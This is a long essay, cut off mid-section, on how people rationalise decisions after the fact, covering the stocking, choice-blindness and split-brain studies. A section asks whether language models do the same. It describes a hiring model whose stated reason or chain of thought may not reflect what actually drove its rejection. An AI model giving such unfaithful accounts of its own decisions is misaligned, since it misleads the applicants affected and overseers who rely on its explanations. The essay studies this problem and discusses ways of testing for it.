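# Rationalisation after the fact in people, and whether machines should share it

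## What it means to give a reason after the fact

Rationalisation means explaining a decision afterwards with a reason that did not produce it. The term entered psychology through psychoanalysis. Sigmund Freud, in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929), credited it to Jones, who had read a short paper called "Rationalization in Everyday Life" at the first psychoanalytic congress, in Salzburg in 1908. Psychologists have since documented the habit extensively, and philosophers argue about how much harm it does. It now also matters to the debate over artificial intelligence, because those who want AI systems to explain their decisions have had to ask how well people explain their own.

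Suppose a manager interviews a job applicant, dislikes her within a few minutes because of her accent, and turns her down on that hunch. When a colleague asks why, he says she had too little experience, and he believes it. Her application does show only two years in the trade, and the advertisement asked for three. But he had read the application before he invited her, and a week earlier he had hired someone else who also had two years.

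### Actual reasons and justifying reasons

A manager might turn down a job applicant with two years of experience because of her accent. The accent is the manager's actual reason, meaning a factor that made a difference to the decision. The applicant would have got the job with a different accent, but not with the same accent and a third year of experience. Her limited experience is a justifying reason, meaning a consideration that supports the decision whether or not it influenced the manager.

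Philosophers usually draw finer distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate the agent and reasons that explain what the agent did. In one of its examples, a corrupt finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she introduces it because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. In another, Othello is motivated to kill Desdemona by her infidelity, but the infidelity never happened, so the killing is explained by his belief in it. The manager's case is odder than either, because the accent explains his decision even though he never took it into account. The accent still counts as an actual reason in the sense above, because an applicant who asks why she lost the job wants to know what made the difference,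 whether or not the manager noticed it.

A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without doing it for that reason. This distinction is easy to miss, and the philosopher Donald Davidson drew it in 1963, in a passage that Speaks (2004) quotes in full in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. Davidson thought that only causation could explain what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason.

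In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) describes rationalisation as the reverse of rational action. A rational agent works out what to do from his beliefs and desires, whereas a rationaliser has already acted and makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. The manager, for example, says no first and then comes up with a reason a competent manager would have had. Cushman adds that people often adopt the beliefs and desires they have made up. If the manager does so, he comes to think less of two years' experience than he did before.

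### Lies, confabulations and honest justifications

If the manager had known that the accent settled the matter, his answer to the colleague would have been a lie. Because he believed his answer, it was a confabulation, a false account of oneself given sincerely. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, also separates confabulation from lying by the lack of intent to deceive, but defines it by lack of grounds rather than falsehood, since a person with no evidence about the causes of a choice may still guess right. That definition seems correct, but it makes little difference in practice because most cases in the literature are both groundless and false.

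Confabulation and rationalisation overlap but are not the same. A confabulation need not concern a decision at all; some patients with damaged memories confabulate about how long they have been married. *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality* (Jefferson, 2018) also distinguishes the two by the speaker's aim. People who confabulate are mainly trying to explain themselves, and they fill a gap because the correct explanation is not available to them. People who rationalise are mainly trying to justify themselves, and a less flattering explanation may be available to them. A manager who felt a flicker of irritation at the accent and would rather not dwell on it fits Jefferson's description of a rationaliser, while one who was influenced by the accent without noticing fits the description of a confabulator. Both would say the same words to the colleague, and very often one answer serves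 both to explain and to justify. Jefferson quotes a definition from *Post hoc ergo propter hoc* (Summers, 2017) that captures this overlap, in which the rationaliser offers a justification of an action as if it were the explanation.

There is nothing wrong with offering a justification late, as long as it isn't presented as if it had been the motive. The manager could have said that he disliked the applicant and couldn't tell why, but that she was a year short of the advertised requirement and this was enough to turn her down. Jefferson describes a similar case, in which someone walks past a beggar in icy rain. When asked about it later, this person admits to having been put off by the cold and the bother of finding a wallet, but adds that giving would have been a mistake anyway, because the beggar would have spent the money on drugs. The argument about drugs may be a bad one, but the speaker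 has made no false claim about why they didn't give. Jefferson still classes this as rationalisation, of a purely self-justifying kind. It is better to call it honest justification and treat it separately, since it misleads nobody about how the decision was made. It is probably rare. Jefferson thinks it takes "a special kind of detachment", because it makes the rightness of one's own act look like an accident.

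Observers can easily mistake a reason based on a factual error for confabulation. Suppose the manager had misread the application, thought it showed six months in the trade, and turned her down for that. "Her experience was thin" would then be false, but it would still be an accurate account of his decision.

### False as history, good as support

The question "Why did you turn her down?" asks both what led to the decision and what justifies it, and an answer can succeed on one count while failing on the other. The manager's answer is false as an account of what led to the decision, but it justifies the decision reasonably well, since the advertisement asked for three years and the candidate had two. Bortolotti gives the clear example of Freya, a shopper who picks the nightgown on her right because of its position, without knowing that the position swayed her. She says that she chose it because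 it was softer. The nightgown is softer, but that isn't why she chose it.

Sometimes the facts don't support the stated reason. Bortolotti also imagines a company director who hires Tim over Arya because of an unnoticed bias, but cites Tim's confidence and relevant experience, although Arya matched him on both. The stated reason neither explains the choice nor justifies it, and giving it also leaves the director with a false belief about Arya.

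Evidence about what caused a decision does not settle whether the decision was justified, or vice versa. The applicant may have been unqualified even if a tribunal proves that her accent was decisive, and she may have been denied a fair hearing even if the employer checks her file and finds her experience thin. Respectable reasons also make the bias behind a decision harder to detect, as Bortolotti's *Confabulation* notes in a blog post on the same hiring example.

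A reason given after the fact can also come to influence later decisions. *A theory of rationalization* (2015), a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, observes that once people have found grounds for a belief, those grounds typically gain some power to sustain it. If the applicant tries again in six months and the manager refuses her again, her thin experience may by then be part of the actual reason, even if it played no part in the first refusal.

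### How people find out their own reasons

Whether the manager could have given a better answer by trying harder depends on how people come to know their own minds. Introspection is learning about one's own mental states or processes in a way not open to an outside observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three conditions for a process to count as introspection, which nearly all contemporary philosophers accept in some version. The process must aim at knowledge of a mind, that mind must be one's own, and the knowledge must concern what is happening now or has just happened. The last condition is a problem for reasons given after the fact. If a colleague asks the manager on Friday about an interview on Monday, he cannot introspect his decision and can at best introspect his present memory of it.

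On the rival account, people infer their own motives much as they would infer a stranger's, from behaviour and common sense. The manager knows that he said no and that managers say no to people with little experience, so he concludes that inexperience was his reason. The colleague, with the same file and the same common sense, would have reached the same wrong conclusion. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people generally explain their choices this way.

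Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception is the best-known version of the idea. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, illustrate it with a party guest who notices that they are eating a lot of clam dip, sees no outside pressure to do so, and infers that they must like it. They point out that the theory leaves open whether the guest has discovered a liking they already had or invented one because they overlooked the grandmother who kept offering them the dip. Most experiments on self-perception show people inventing a preference. Wilson and Dunn attribute this to the experimental method, because it is far easier to trick people into inferring a preference they never had than to find people with a hidden preference and watch them uncover it.

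So the observer's method doesn't have to go wrong. If the manager looked back over two years of rejections and found that one accent kept recurring, he would have learned something about himself that introspection had not shown him. Wilson and Dunn doubt that introspection could have shown him this. They think of it as building a story out of whatever is conscious, which may or may not fit what isn't, rather than as an archaeological dig that uncovers the buried motive with enough effort.

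Hardly anyone accepts the rival account in full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even Nisbett and Wilson denied only that people have special access to the processes behind their attitudes, and accepted that people know their attitudes and current sensations with near certainty. On that view, the manager easily knows that he disliked the applicant but has no privileged way of knowing why.

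### How a language model produces an answer and an explanation

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, continues text using a network that contains a very large set of numbers. Its developers set those numbers by training the network to predict a vast body of writing, then adjust them by rewarding the outputs they prefer. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

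Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications. The model receives an applicant's file and outputs a rejection, and when the employer asks why, it outputs that her experience is thin. It generated this explanation the same way it generated the rejection, token by token, as a continuation of all the preceding text, which now includes the rejection. The network can draw on intermediate results from its processing of the earlier text, so the explanation may carry real information about what drove the decision, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it does. The training text is full of people giving respectable reasons for turning applicants down, so the model can produce a plausible reason regardless of what caused the rejection.

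Many current models also write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, whereas the manager gave an explanation afterwards. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the working can help to produce the answer, much as figures on paper help with long division. But it doesn't have to, since the name at the top of the file might tilt the network towards rejection from the start, and the model might then write three paragraphs about experience that reach the same result.

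Faithfulness is how far a stated explanation matches the process that produced the output. It doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounds or whether the answer is correct. One way to test it is to change a single detail. If changing only the name on a job application turns a rejection into an offer, the name was a reason for the rejection, and an explanation that mentions only experience is unfaithful at least by omission. Experience may have counted too, so the explanation could still be partly faithful. Another way is interpretability research, which examines a model's internal computation directly instead of relying on the model's explanation.

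### Norvig's remark

Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, compared machine explanations with human ones at an event in Sydney in June 2017. According to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, Norvig said cognitive psychologists had found that asking people about a decision does not really reveal how they made it. People decide first, and when somebody asks, "they generate an explanation and that may not be the true explanation". Norvig suggested that machine learning might do the same, with engineers training one system to get an answer and another to explain it. Post hoc explanation tools, which approximate an opaque model to estimate which inputs mattered, already work somewhat like this.

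The claim about people met little resistance, even from critics. The statistician Roger Peng was "genuinely amazed" by the article, but in *The Machines Learn But We Don't* (2017) he found this part of it reasonable. The claim is only that an explanation *may* not be true, which is compatible with such explanations being true most of the time. How often people get their own reasons right is a question for experiment.

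To show that a stated explanation may not be the right one, Norvig imagined a bank refusing him a loan and citing too little collateral. The bank might instead have disliked his skin colour, and he could not tell from the explanation alone. A large collection of the bank's decisions could reveal a bias that no single decision would show. TechCentral.ie's *Google's research chief questions value of explainable AI* (2017), a longer report of the same event, says he added that with a machine one can also alter the input slightly and see whether the output changes. In an undated interview, AI Podcast's *Peter Norvig*, he says he prefers to talk about trust, validation and verification rather than explainability alone.

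Meanwhile, TechCentral.ie described the European Union's data protection regulation, then due to take effect in May 2018, as creating a right to ask for the reason behind an automated decision. The kind of reason matters, because an applicant turned down by a machine could receive a sound justification and still learn nothing about how the machine reached its decision.

Some hold that the human standard is enough for machines. Their main support is the equal opacity argument, that machines need be no more transparent than people because people are opaque too. Others hold that a machine must give its actual reasons, so if the accent or the name decided the matter, the explanation must include that. A third view is that the reasoning itself should be repeatable and open to checking. The same file, submitted again, should get the same decision by the same steps, and anyone who doubts a step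 should be able to go through it.

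## Experiments in which people misstate why they chose

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) made the best-known experimental case that people invent their reasons, and most later work either builds on it or disputes it. Nisbett and Wilson borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. Someone asked for their mother's maiden name answers at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it came to them. They are aware of the product of remembering, the name, but not of the process that found it.

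Several psychologists had already suggested that people can't observe the processes behind their judgements and choices. Nisbett and Wilson were sympathetic, but pointed out that the evidence came from research on perception and memory. Another difficulty was that people talk fluently about why they took a job or dislike a neighbour, but can say almost nothing about how they remembered a name. If they can't observe the process in either case, their fluent answers must come from somewhere else.

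Nisbett and Wilson think the reasons people give for their choices come from theories about what causes what, which people hold before they choose and mostly share with those around them. Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, came up with the obvious answer, and used private knowledge only to check that no one he strongly disliked was there.

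On this account, people are often right about their reasons. A man who has just been punched by a stranger will correctly say that he dislikes the stranger because of the punch. He is right because the punch was hard to miss and is an obvious reason to dislike someone, and a bystander would have given the same explanation. The theory predicts mistakes when the actual reason is inconspicuous or seems an unlikely cause, especially if a more plausible one is available.

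### Stockings, detergent and a pair of cords

In the stocking study, interviewers in a shop posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. A companion study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a preference for the right. Bortolotti imagines Freya as a participant in this second study, and the nightgown she chose really was softer. A stocking shopper who said that one pair had a better knit, however, was wrong about the stockings as well as about the reason for the choice.

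Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guess that shoppers look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until the end. They also concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly, and that position may have been only one of several causes. Philosophers still disagree about what the study implies. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it misidentify the target of introspection.

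Embarrassment is less likely to explain the results of a study in which 81 students memorised word pairs and then did a word-association task. One pair was "ocean" and "moon", which the researchers expected to bring the brand name Tide to mind when students were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair doubled the frequency of the target answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

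When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. Their agreement is poor evidence of insight, because the number who reported an influence did not match the number each pair had actually influenced, which the researchers estimated from a group that had not seen that pair. For some target words, no students reported an influence. For others, more students reported an influence than had probably been influenced, in one case more than twice as many.

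In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to find as many ways as they could to tie the ends together. Most people missed the solution of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it. After several minutes Maier would casually walk past and brush a cord so that it moved, and people typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of those who solved it this way credited the hint, even under persistent questioning. One psychology professor said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees across a river. Maier also showed some people a useless hint first, twirling a weight on a cord, which he knew did not help anyone. All of them said that this hint had helped and the real one had not. So even the people who correctly credited the real hint may have just been choosing the most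 plausible explanation they could see.

People also report influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving. In another study, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Most students who watched the film out of focus said, correctly, that the blur had made no difference.

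In making these mistakes, people accept causes that sound plausible and reject causes that don't, with little regard to which ones influenced them. This rules out a simpler explanation of the stocking study, that people merely overlook small influences, because they would then leave causes out but not add them.

People sometimes get the direction of influence wrong. For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke English with a European accent. He was friendly in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the friendly version mostly found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating. The accent was the same in both films, so how much the students liked him must have affected their view of it. But the students who saw the cold version said that his accent, looks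 and mannerisms had made them like him less.

These studies cannot show how often people are wrong about why they chose in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They also report that most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many of the things they expected to have no effect did, so their predictions were about as inaccurate as the participants' reports. One would expect this if experimenters and participants were relying on the same theories about what influences people.

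### Can a stranger guess as well?

Nisbett and Wilson propose testing whether people are aware of their reasons by comparing people's reports with the guesses of outside observers who have only a general description of the situation. The reports must be more accurate than the guesses, because a correct explanation is not evidence of introspection if someone with no access to the speaker's mind could have given it too.

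Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran this test with a job application. Women read a long file on an applicant for a post as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors independently. The file might or might not say that the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and the reader might or might not expect to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was, and then said how each factor had affected each rating. Because the factors varied between readers, the researchers could calculate the actual effects and compare them with the reported ones.

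Without seeing a file, the observers answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was physically attractive.

| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The readers accurately reported what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence. But the observers' guesses also correlated .98 with the actual effects, since everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were almost worthless, and the observers' guesses were equally poor.

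The tie counts against introspection because the readers had read the whole file, formed the impressions themselves and answered the questions soon afterwards. If they could also observe how the details had influenced them, they should have done better than people who knew only a one-line summary. The two groups also made largely the same mistakes, whereas groups working from different information would be expected to make different ones. The simplest explanation is that both relied on common sense.

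A tie shows that the readers' answers can be explained without introspection, but it does not prove that they failed to introspect. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, since each compares averages for only five details, and averaging could easily hide a few perceptive readers.

Nisbett and Wilson apply the same reasoning to experts. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can say, with some accuracy, how much weight they give to different indicators. But they were taught which weights to use, so a stockbroker's description of a colleague's judgements might fit his own equally well. People do sometimes predict their own reactions better than observers can. For example, a man may know that he loathes being slapped on the back by strangers, which most people would find only mildly annoying. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to his knowledge of his own past reactions, which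 an observer lacks, rather than to direct access to the mental process.

Later researchers tried to improve the comparison but made little progress. By 1987 the psychologist Peter White had concluded that the original proposal was untestable, because nobody could determine how far introspection contributed to a given report, and that tests of a simpler version had been inconclusive. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) recount this history in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* and conclude that the practical problem was a lack of clear examples of truthful and invented reports to compare.

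### Choice blindness

It was also hard to show from the earlier experiments that any particular person had misstated their reasons. A preference for the right-hand nightgown across 378 shoppers shows that position influenced many of them, but any one shopper who chose that nightgown may have wanted it for its softness. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to avoid this problem.

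The experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant points to the one they find more attractive. The experimenter lays the photographs face down, slides one across the table and asks the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. Usually it is the photograph they pointed to. On some trials, however, the experimenter has hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. He slides over the hidden card and covers the original with his sleeve, so the participant picks up the face they rejected seconds earlier. The researchers call the failure to notice this swap "choice blindness".

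Each of 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the faces in three of the pairs. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had unlimited time. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including swaps that they said afterwards they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%. Participants with unlimited time noticed more often, but they still caught at most 27% of the swaps at the time, even when the faces were dissimilar. Across the whole experiment, swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to detect than swaps between similar ones.

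The participants then explained choices they had not made. Some of the explanations could not have applied to the original choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman but was now holding a photograph of a dark-haired one might say that he chose her for her dark hair. These explanations show that a particular person confabulated, which the stocking study could not show. A few explanations fit only the original choice. Someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman might say that he chose her because she smiled, which was true of the woman he had picked, so the original choice still influenced his explanation. Many other explanations were too general to link to either face.

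Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. Their scores did not differ between real and swapped choices. Participants were not lost for words more often after a swap. They did question their own motives more often, but in only 5% of the explanations that followed a swap. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, in which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting is "something that needs to be argued for".

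### Comparing real and invented reasons

Raters might have missed subtler signs, so the same group, at Lund University in Sweden, repeated the experiment with 80 new participants and analysed the transcripts word by word. After excluding detected swaps and unusable recordings, Johansson and colleagues had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. Some participants gave short answers, averaging 20 words. The experimenter encouraged others to keep talking for up to a minute, and their answers averaged 97 words.

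Explanations of swapped choices were no more hesitant and no less personal than explanations of choices participants had actually made. The researchers looked for signs that someone was defending a choice they never made, such as more hedging, hesitation and nervous laughter, and fewer details. They also used measures from research on lying, which had found that liars use "I" and "me" less often than people telling the truth. Participants praised a face's eyes, mouth or hair in much the same terms whether or not they had chosen it.

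The researchers found two differences, both only in the long answers. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words when people explained a real choice and 7.8% when they explained a swapped one. For positive adjectives, the figures were 4.7% and 3.7%. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if people had more to say about a face they really liked. But the researchers made nearly fifty comparisons, and chance alone would probably have produced about two results this strong. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 recordings, although that is a weak check because those participants gave only short answers.

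Someone explaining a swapped choice cannot be reporting how they came to choose that face, since they didn't choose it. They must have put the explanation together some other way, perhaps by looking at the photograph in their hand and finding something to like. If explanations of real choices came from a memory of the decision, we would expect them to be richer, surer or at least different, but the two kinds are hard to tell apart. People may therefore put both together in the same way, and the explanation of a real choice may fit only because the right photograph is in front of them.

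This is a reason for suspicion but falls well short of proof, because true and false explanations can use the same words. People say "she has nice eyes" about a face whether or not the eyes were why they chose it. The analysis shows that fluency, detail and confidence are poor evidence that someone is reporting an actual reason. A listener who relied on them would have believed most of the people who were explaining choices they had never made.

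### How often people notice

Choosing between strangers' faces is unfamiliar and has no consequences, so later experiments used choices that people actually make. For *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket with jars that opened at both ends and held a different jam or tea in each half. After 180 shoppers had tried two jams and two teas and named their favourites, an experimenter secretly turned the jars over for one of the two products, and the shoppers explained their preference while sampling the one they had rejected. They detected about a third of the swaps, on a generous count that included shoppers who said only that the flavour or smell seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. About 14% objected on the spot. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers detected no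 more than half of the swaps.

The researchers had expected people to pay more attention if they could take their favourite home. The promise of a gift made no difference for jam. For tea, shoppers who expected a gift detected fewer of the swaps, 20% against 46% for the rest.

Detection rates were similar for financial choices. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, asked 98 people in Ireland to build five imaginary pension portfolios, one after another, and to explain each as it appeared on a screen. In the second and fourth portfolios, the researchers had secretly replaced one fund. Participants caught 24.5% of the replacements when the new fund resembled the old one, and between 33.8% and 50% when its level of risk was clearly different. The range is wide because the experiment ended for anyone who caught the first replacement, and the higher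 figure assumes that all of them would have caught the second. People who knew more about finance noticed more often. When participants noticed nothing, 62% of their explanations kept to their original preferences, and only 20% implied a significant change of preference. Replacing one fund among several changes less than replacing one face with another, and it seems to leave people's original aims largely in place.

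Hall, Johansson and Strandberg's *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012) tested whether people notice when their moral and political opinions are reversed. It asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A hidden strip of paper then came away from the form and reversed the meaning of two of them, so that someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of e-mail now appeared to want it permitted. Participants corrected between 44% and 50% of the reversals, more than in the experiments with faces or jam, but 69% of them accepted at least one, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. They were more likely to correct statements they had strongly agreed or disagreed with, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversed answers at the very ends of the scale.

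*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar experiment on voters before the Swedish general election of 2010. While a participant filled in a questionnaire on 12 campaign issues, the experimenter secretly prepared a second set of answers favouring the other side, then stuck it over the first. The 113 voters in this condition corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 47% of the voters corrected none. People who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views did no better than the rest. Many also shifted their voting intention towards the altered answers, which raises the separate question of whether invented reasons later guide people.

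Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, and did not find that shift. They did find that people were less confident about altered answers than about their own, even when they hadn't detected the alteration. The supermarket shoppers showed no such drop. If the Argentine result is typical of opinions, people who defend an altered answer may still have some sense that it isn't theirs.

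Recent work has reproduced the basic effect, but how often people notice the swap depends heavily on the setting. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, ran a computer version of the face experiment with 77 students, who noticed about one swap in five. Partway through, some of the students saw a fake error message, and an actor playing a researcher came in and handled it either competently or incompetently. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher said that they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. People evidently trust an experimenter to hand back the right photograph, and this trust may explain some of what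 looks like ignorance of their own choice.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found much higher rates in two computer experiments. Participants immediately reported 56% of the swaps when the pictures were colour photographs and 60% when they were black-and-white faces. Afterwards they correctly identified most of the unreported photograph swaps but only 29% of the unreported face swaps, so some participants had probably noticed swaps and kept quiet. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that memory and hindsight may distort these later identifications, and that people may have different reasons for keeping quiet when an experimenter performs the swap by hand.

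## Brain patients, moral judgement and the timing of decisions

Someone who defends a swapped photograph may have noticed the swap and kept quiet about it. This doubt is weaker in experiments on split-brain patients, because surgery has left the half of the brain that speaks with little access to what the other half sees.

### Split-brain patients

The two halves of the brain, or hemispheres, exchange information mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of nerve fibres. In rare cases of severe epilepsy, surgeons cut this bundle to stop seizures from spreading. The first 26 patients had the operation in Rochester, New York, in the 1940s, and researchers saw little change in how they thought or behaved. In 1962 Michael Gazzaniga, then a graduate student in Roger Sperry's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, began to test a new patient and found a striking change.

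When people stare at a dot on a screen, what lies on each side of the dot goes to the opposite hemisphere of the brain. An experimenter can therefore show a picture to one hemisphere by flashing it on one side of the dot and removing it before the eyes can move. Each hemisphere also controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. When Gazzaniga flashed images to his patient's right hemisphere, the man said he saw nothing, but his left hand pressed a button each time one appeared.

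Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the most famous trial in 1978. They showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere of a teenage patient, P.S., and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to matching pictures on cards in full view. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The shovel went with the snow, but the hemisphere that was speaking had seen only the claw, and it could now see his left hand pointing at a shovel. P.S. could have said that he didn't know why he had chosen the shovel, but he gave an explanation that fitted both facts and showed no sign of doubt.

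Written commands produced similar answers. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* describes a patient whose right hemisphere could read. When researchers flashed the words "stand up" to it, he stood, and when they asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that looks for explanations of whatever happens, including the person's own behaviour, and fits them into a continuous story. He believes everyone has one. The interpreter would also explain why split-brain patients report feeling as whole as they did before the operation.

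The evidence comes from very few people. Gazzaniga estimates that at least 100 patients have had the operation, but fewer than a dozen took part in most of the research, and fewer still had a right hemisphere that could read commands. All of them had lived with severe epilepsy, which may have reorganised their brains before surgery. Surgeons also cut different connections in different patients, as de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain*, a joint review by researchers who disagree about what the operation does to consciousness.

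The main criticism is that the two hemispheres are less isolated than the classic account suggests. According to de Haan and colleagues, patients can detect and locate an object anywhere in view and report it with either hand or in words. When the early patients said they saw nothing, they may have meant they couldn't identify what they saw. Deeper brain connections survive the operation, and one hemisphere may also learn to pick up cues from the other, such as a slight movement of the eyes or face. Myers (1984) found that patients could not name complex pictures shown to the right hemisphere but could often say what category the pictures belonged to or how they evaluated them.

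P.S.'s speaking hemisphere may therefore have had some vague impression of the snow scene. If so, he was less ignorant of it, but his explanation was still wrong, because his choice of the shovel had nothing to do with a chicken shed. The criticism weakens the idea of two separate minds in one head more than it weakens the claim that he confabulated.

New patients have partly restored the classic account. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people whose whole corpus callosum had been cut and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. When an experimenter touched a finger of TJ, one of the patients with a complete cut, TJ could indicate the spot with the same hand in all 26 trials. She could indicate the matching spot on her other hand in only 4 of 30 trials, no better than guessing. The other two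 patients with complete cuts also failed to transfer touch between their hands. BT made no mistakes on this test and showed no sign of a split on the others, six years or more after his operation. Brain scans in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* also indicate that a small remnant can keep the hemispheres working together. These results make it more plausible that the 1940s patients seemed normal because their surgeons had left some fibres uncut, as Gazzaniga has long suspected.

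The new work adds only an anecdote about the interpreter. TJ tried to copy a pattern with coloured blocks using her right hand, but could not even arrange four of them in a square. She said something was wrong with her vision. She then quickly copied most of the patterns with her left hand, so her eyesight cannot have been the problem. Bekir and colleagues suggest that her left hemisphere was rationalising the failure. But she made only two attempts with her right hand, and poor vision is a reasonable first guess for anyone whose hand suddenly can't do something simple. More evidence may follow, since an undated abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society describes brain scans of eight adult patients, six of them with complete cuts.

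P.S.'s case shows that a person can be unaware of the real reason for a choice, invent another and not notice that anything is missing. Split-brain studies can't show how often this happens in everyone else. In an intact brain, the information about the snow would have reached the speaking hemisphere, and P.S. would presumably have given the right answer. How often people invent reasons in ordinary life depends on how much of their own decisions they can't observe.

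Wilson and Dunn think people cannot observe much of their own minds, because much of the mind works without consciousness even in healthy people. They cite experiments on joggers who had just finished a long run. The tired joggers described a hill as steeper than they otherwise would, but when they tilted a board to match its slope, they were as accurate as ever. The part of the mind that guided their hands used information that their verbal judgement did not.

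### Confabulation after a stroke

Brain damage can also lead people to invent reasons. Some people who lose the use of their left arm after a stroke in the right hemisphere deny that anything is wrong with it, a condition called anosognosia. In the 1990s the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran asked one such woman why she wasn't moving her arm. She answered as someone with a working arm might, saying that medical students had been prodding her all day and she didn't want to use it.

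Most people with a paralysed arm know that it is paralysed, which is a reason to doubt that this patient is just an extreme case of what everyone does. They may be just as good at inventing explanations, but she probably differs from them in having failed to reject hers when everything around her contradicted it. The stroke may have damaged whatever normally does that checking, in which case we can learn little from her behaviour about people who can still check.

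She may even have had the information. Ramachandran ran cold water into the left ear of another patient who denied her paralysis, which stimulates the balance organs and, through them, the right hemisphere. For a short time the patient admitted that her arm had been paralysed for days, but hours later she denied it again. She seems to have known about the paralysis in some form while she was denying it, whereas P.S. could not have known about the snow.

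### Reading one's own mind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has developed the most detailed theory of why healthy people would confabulate. People have a mental faculty, often called mind-reading or theory of mind, for working out what others think and want. It interprets what someone does and says in light of the circumstances. Carruthers argues that people use the same faculty on themselves and have no other way to learn about their own judgements and decisions.

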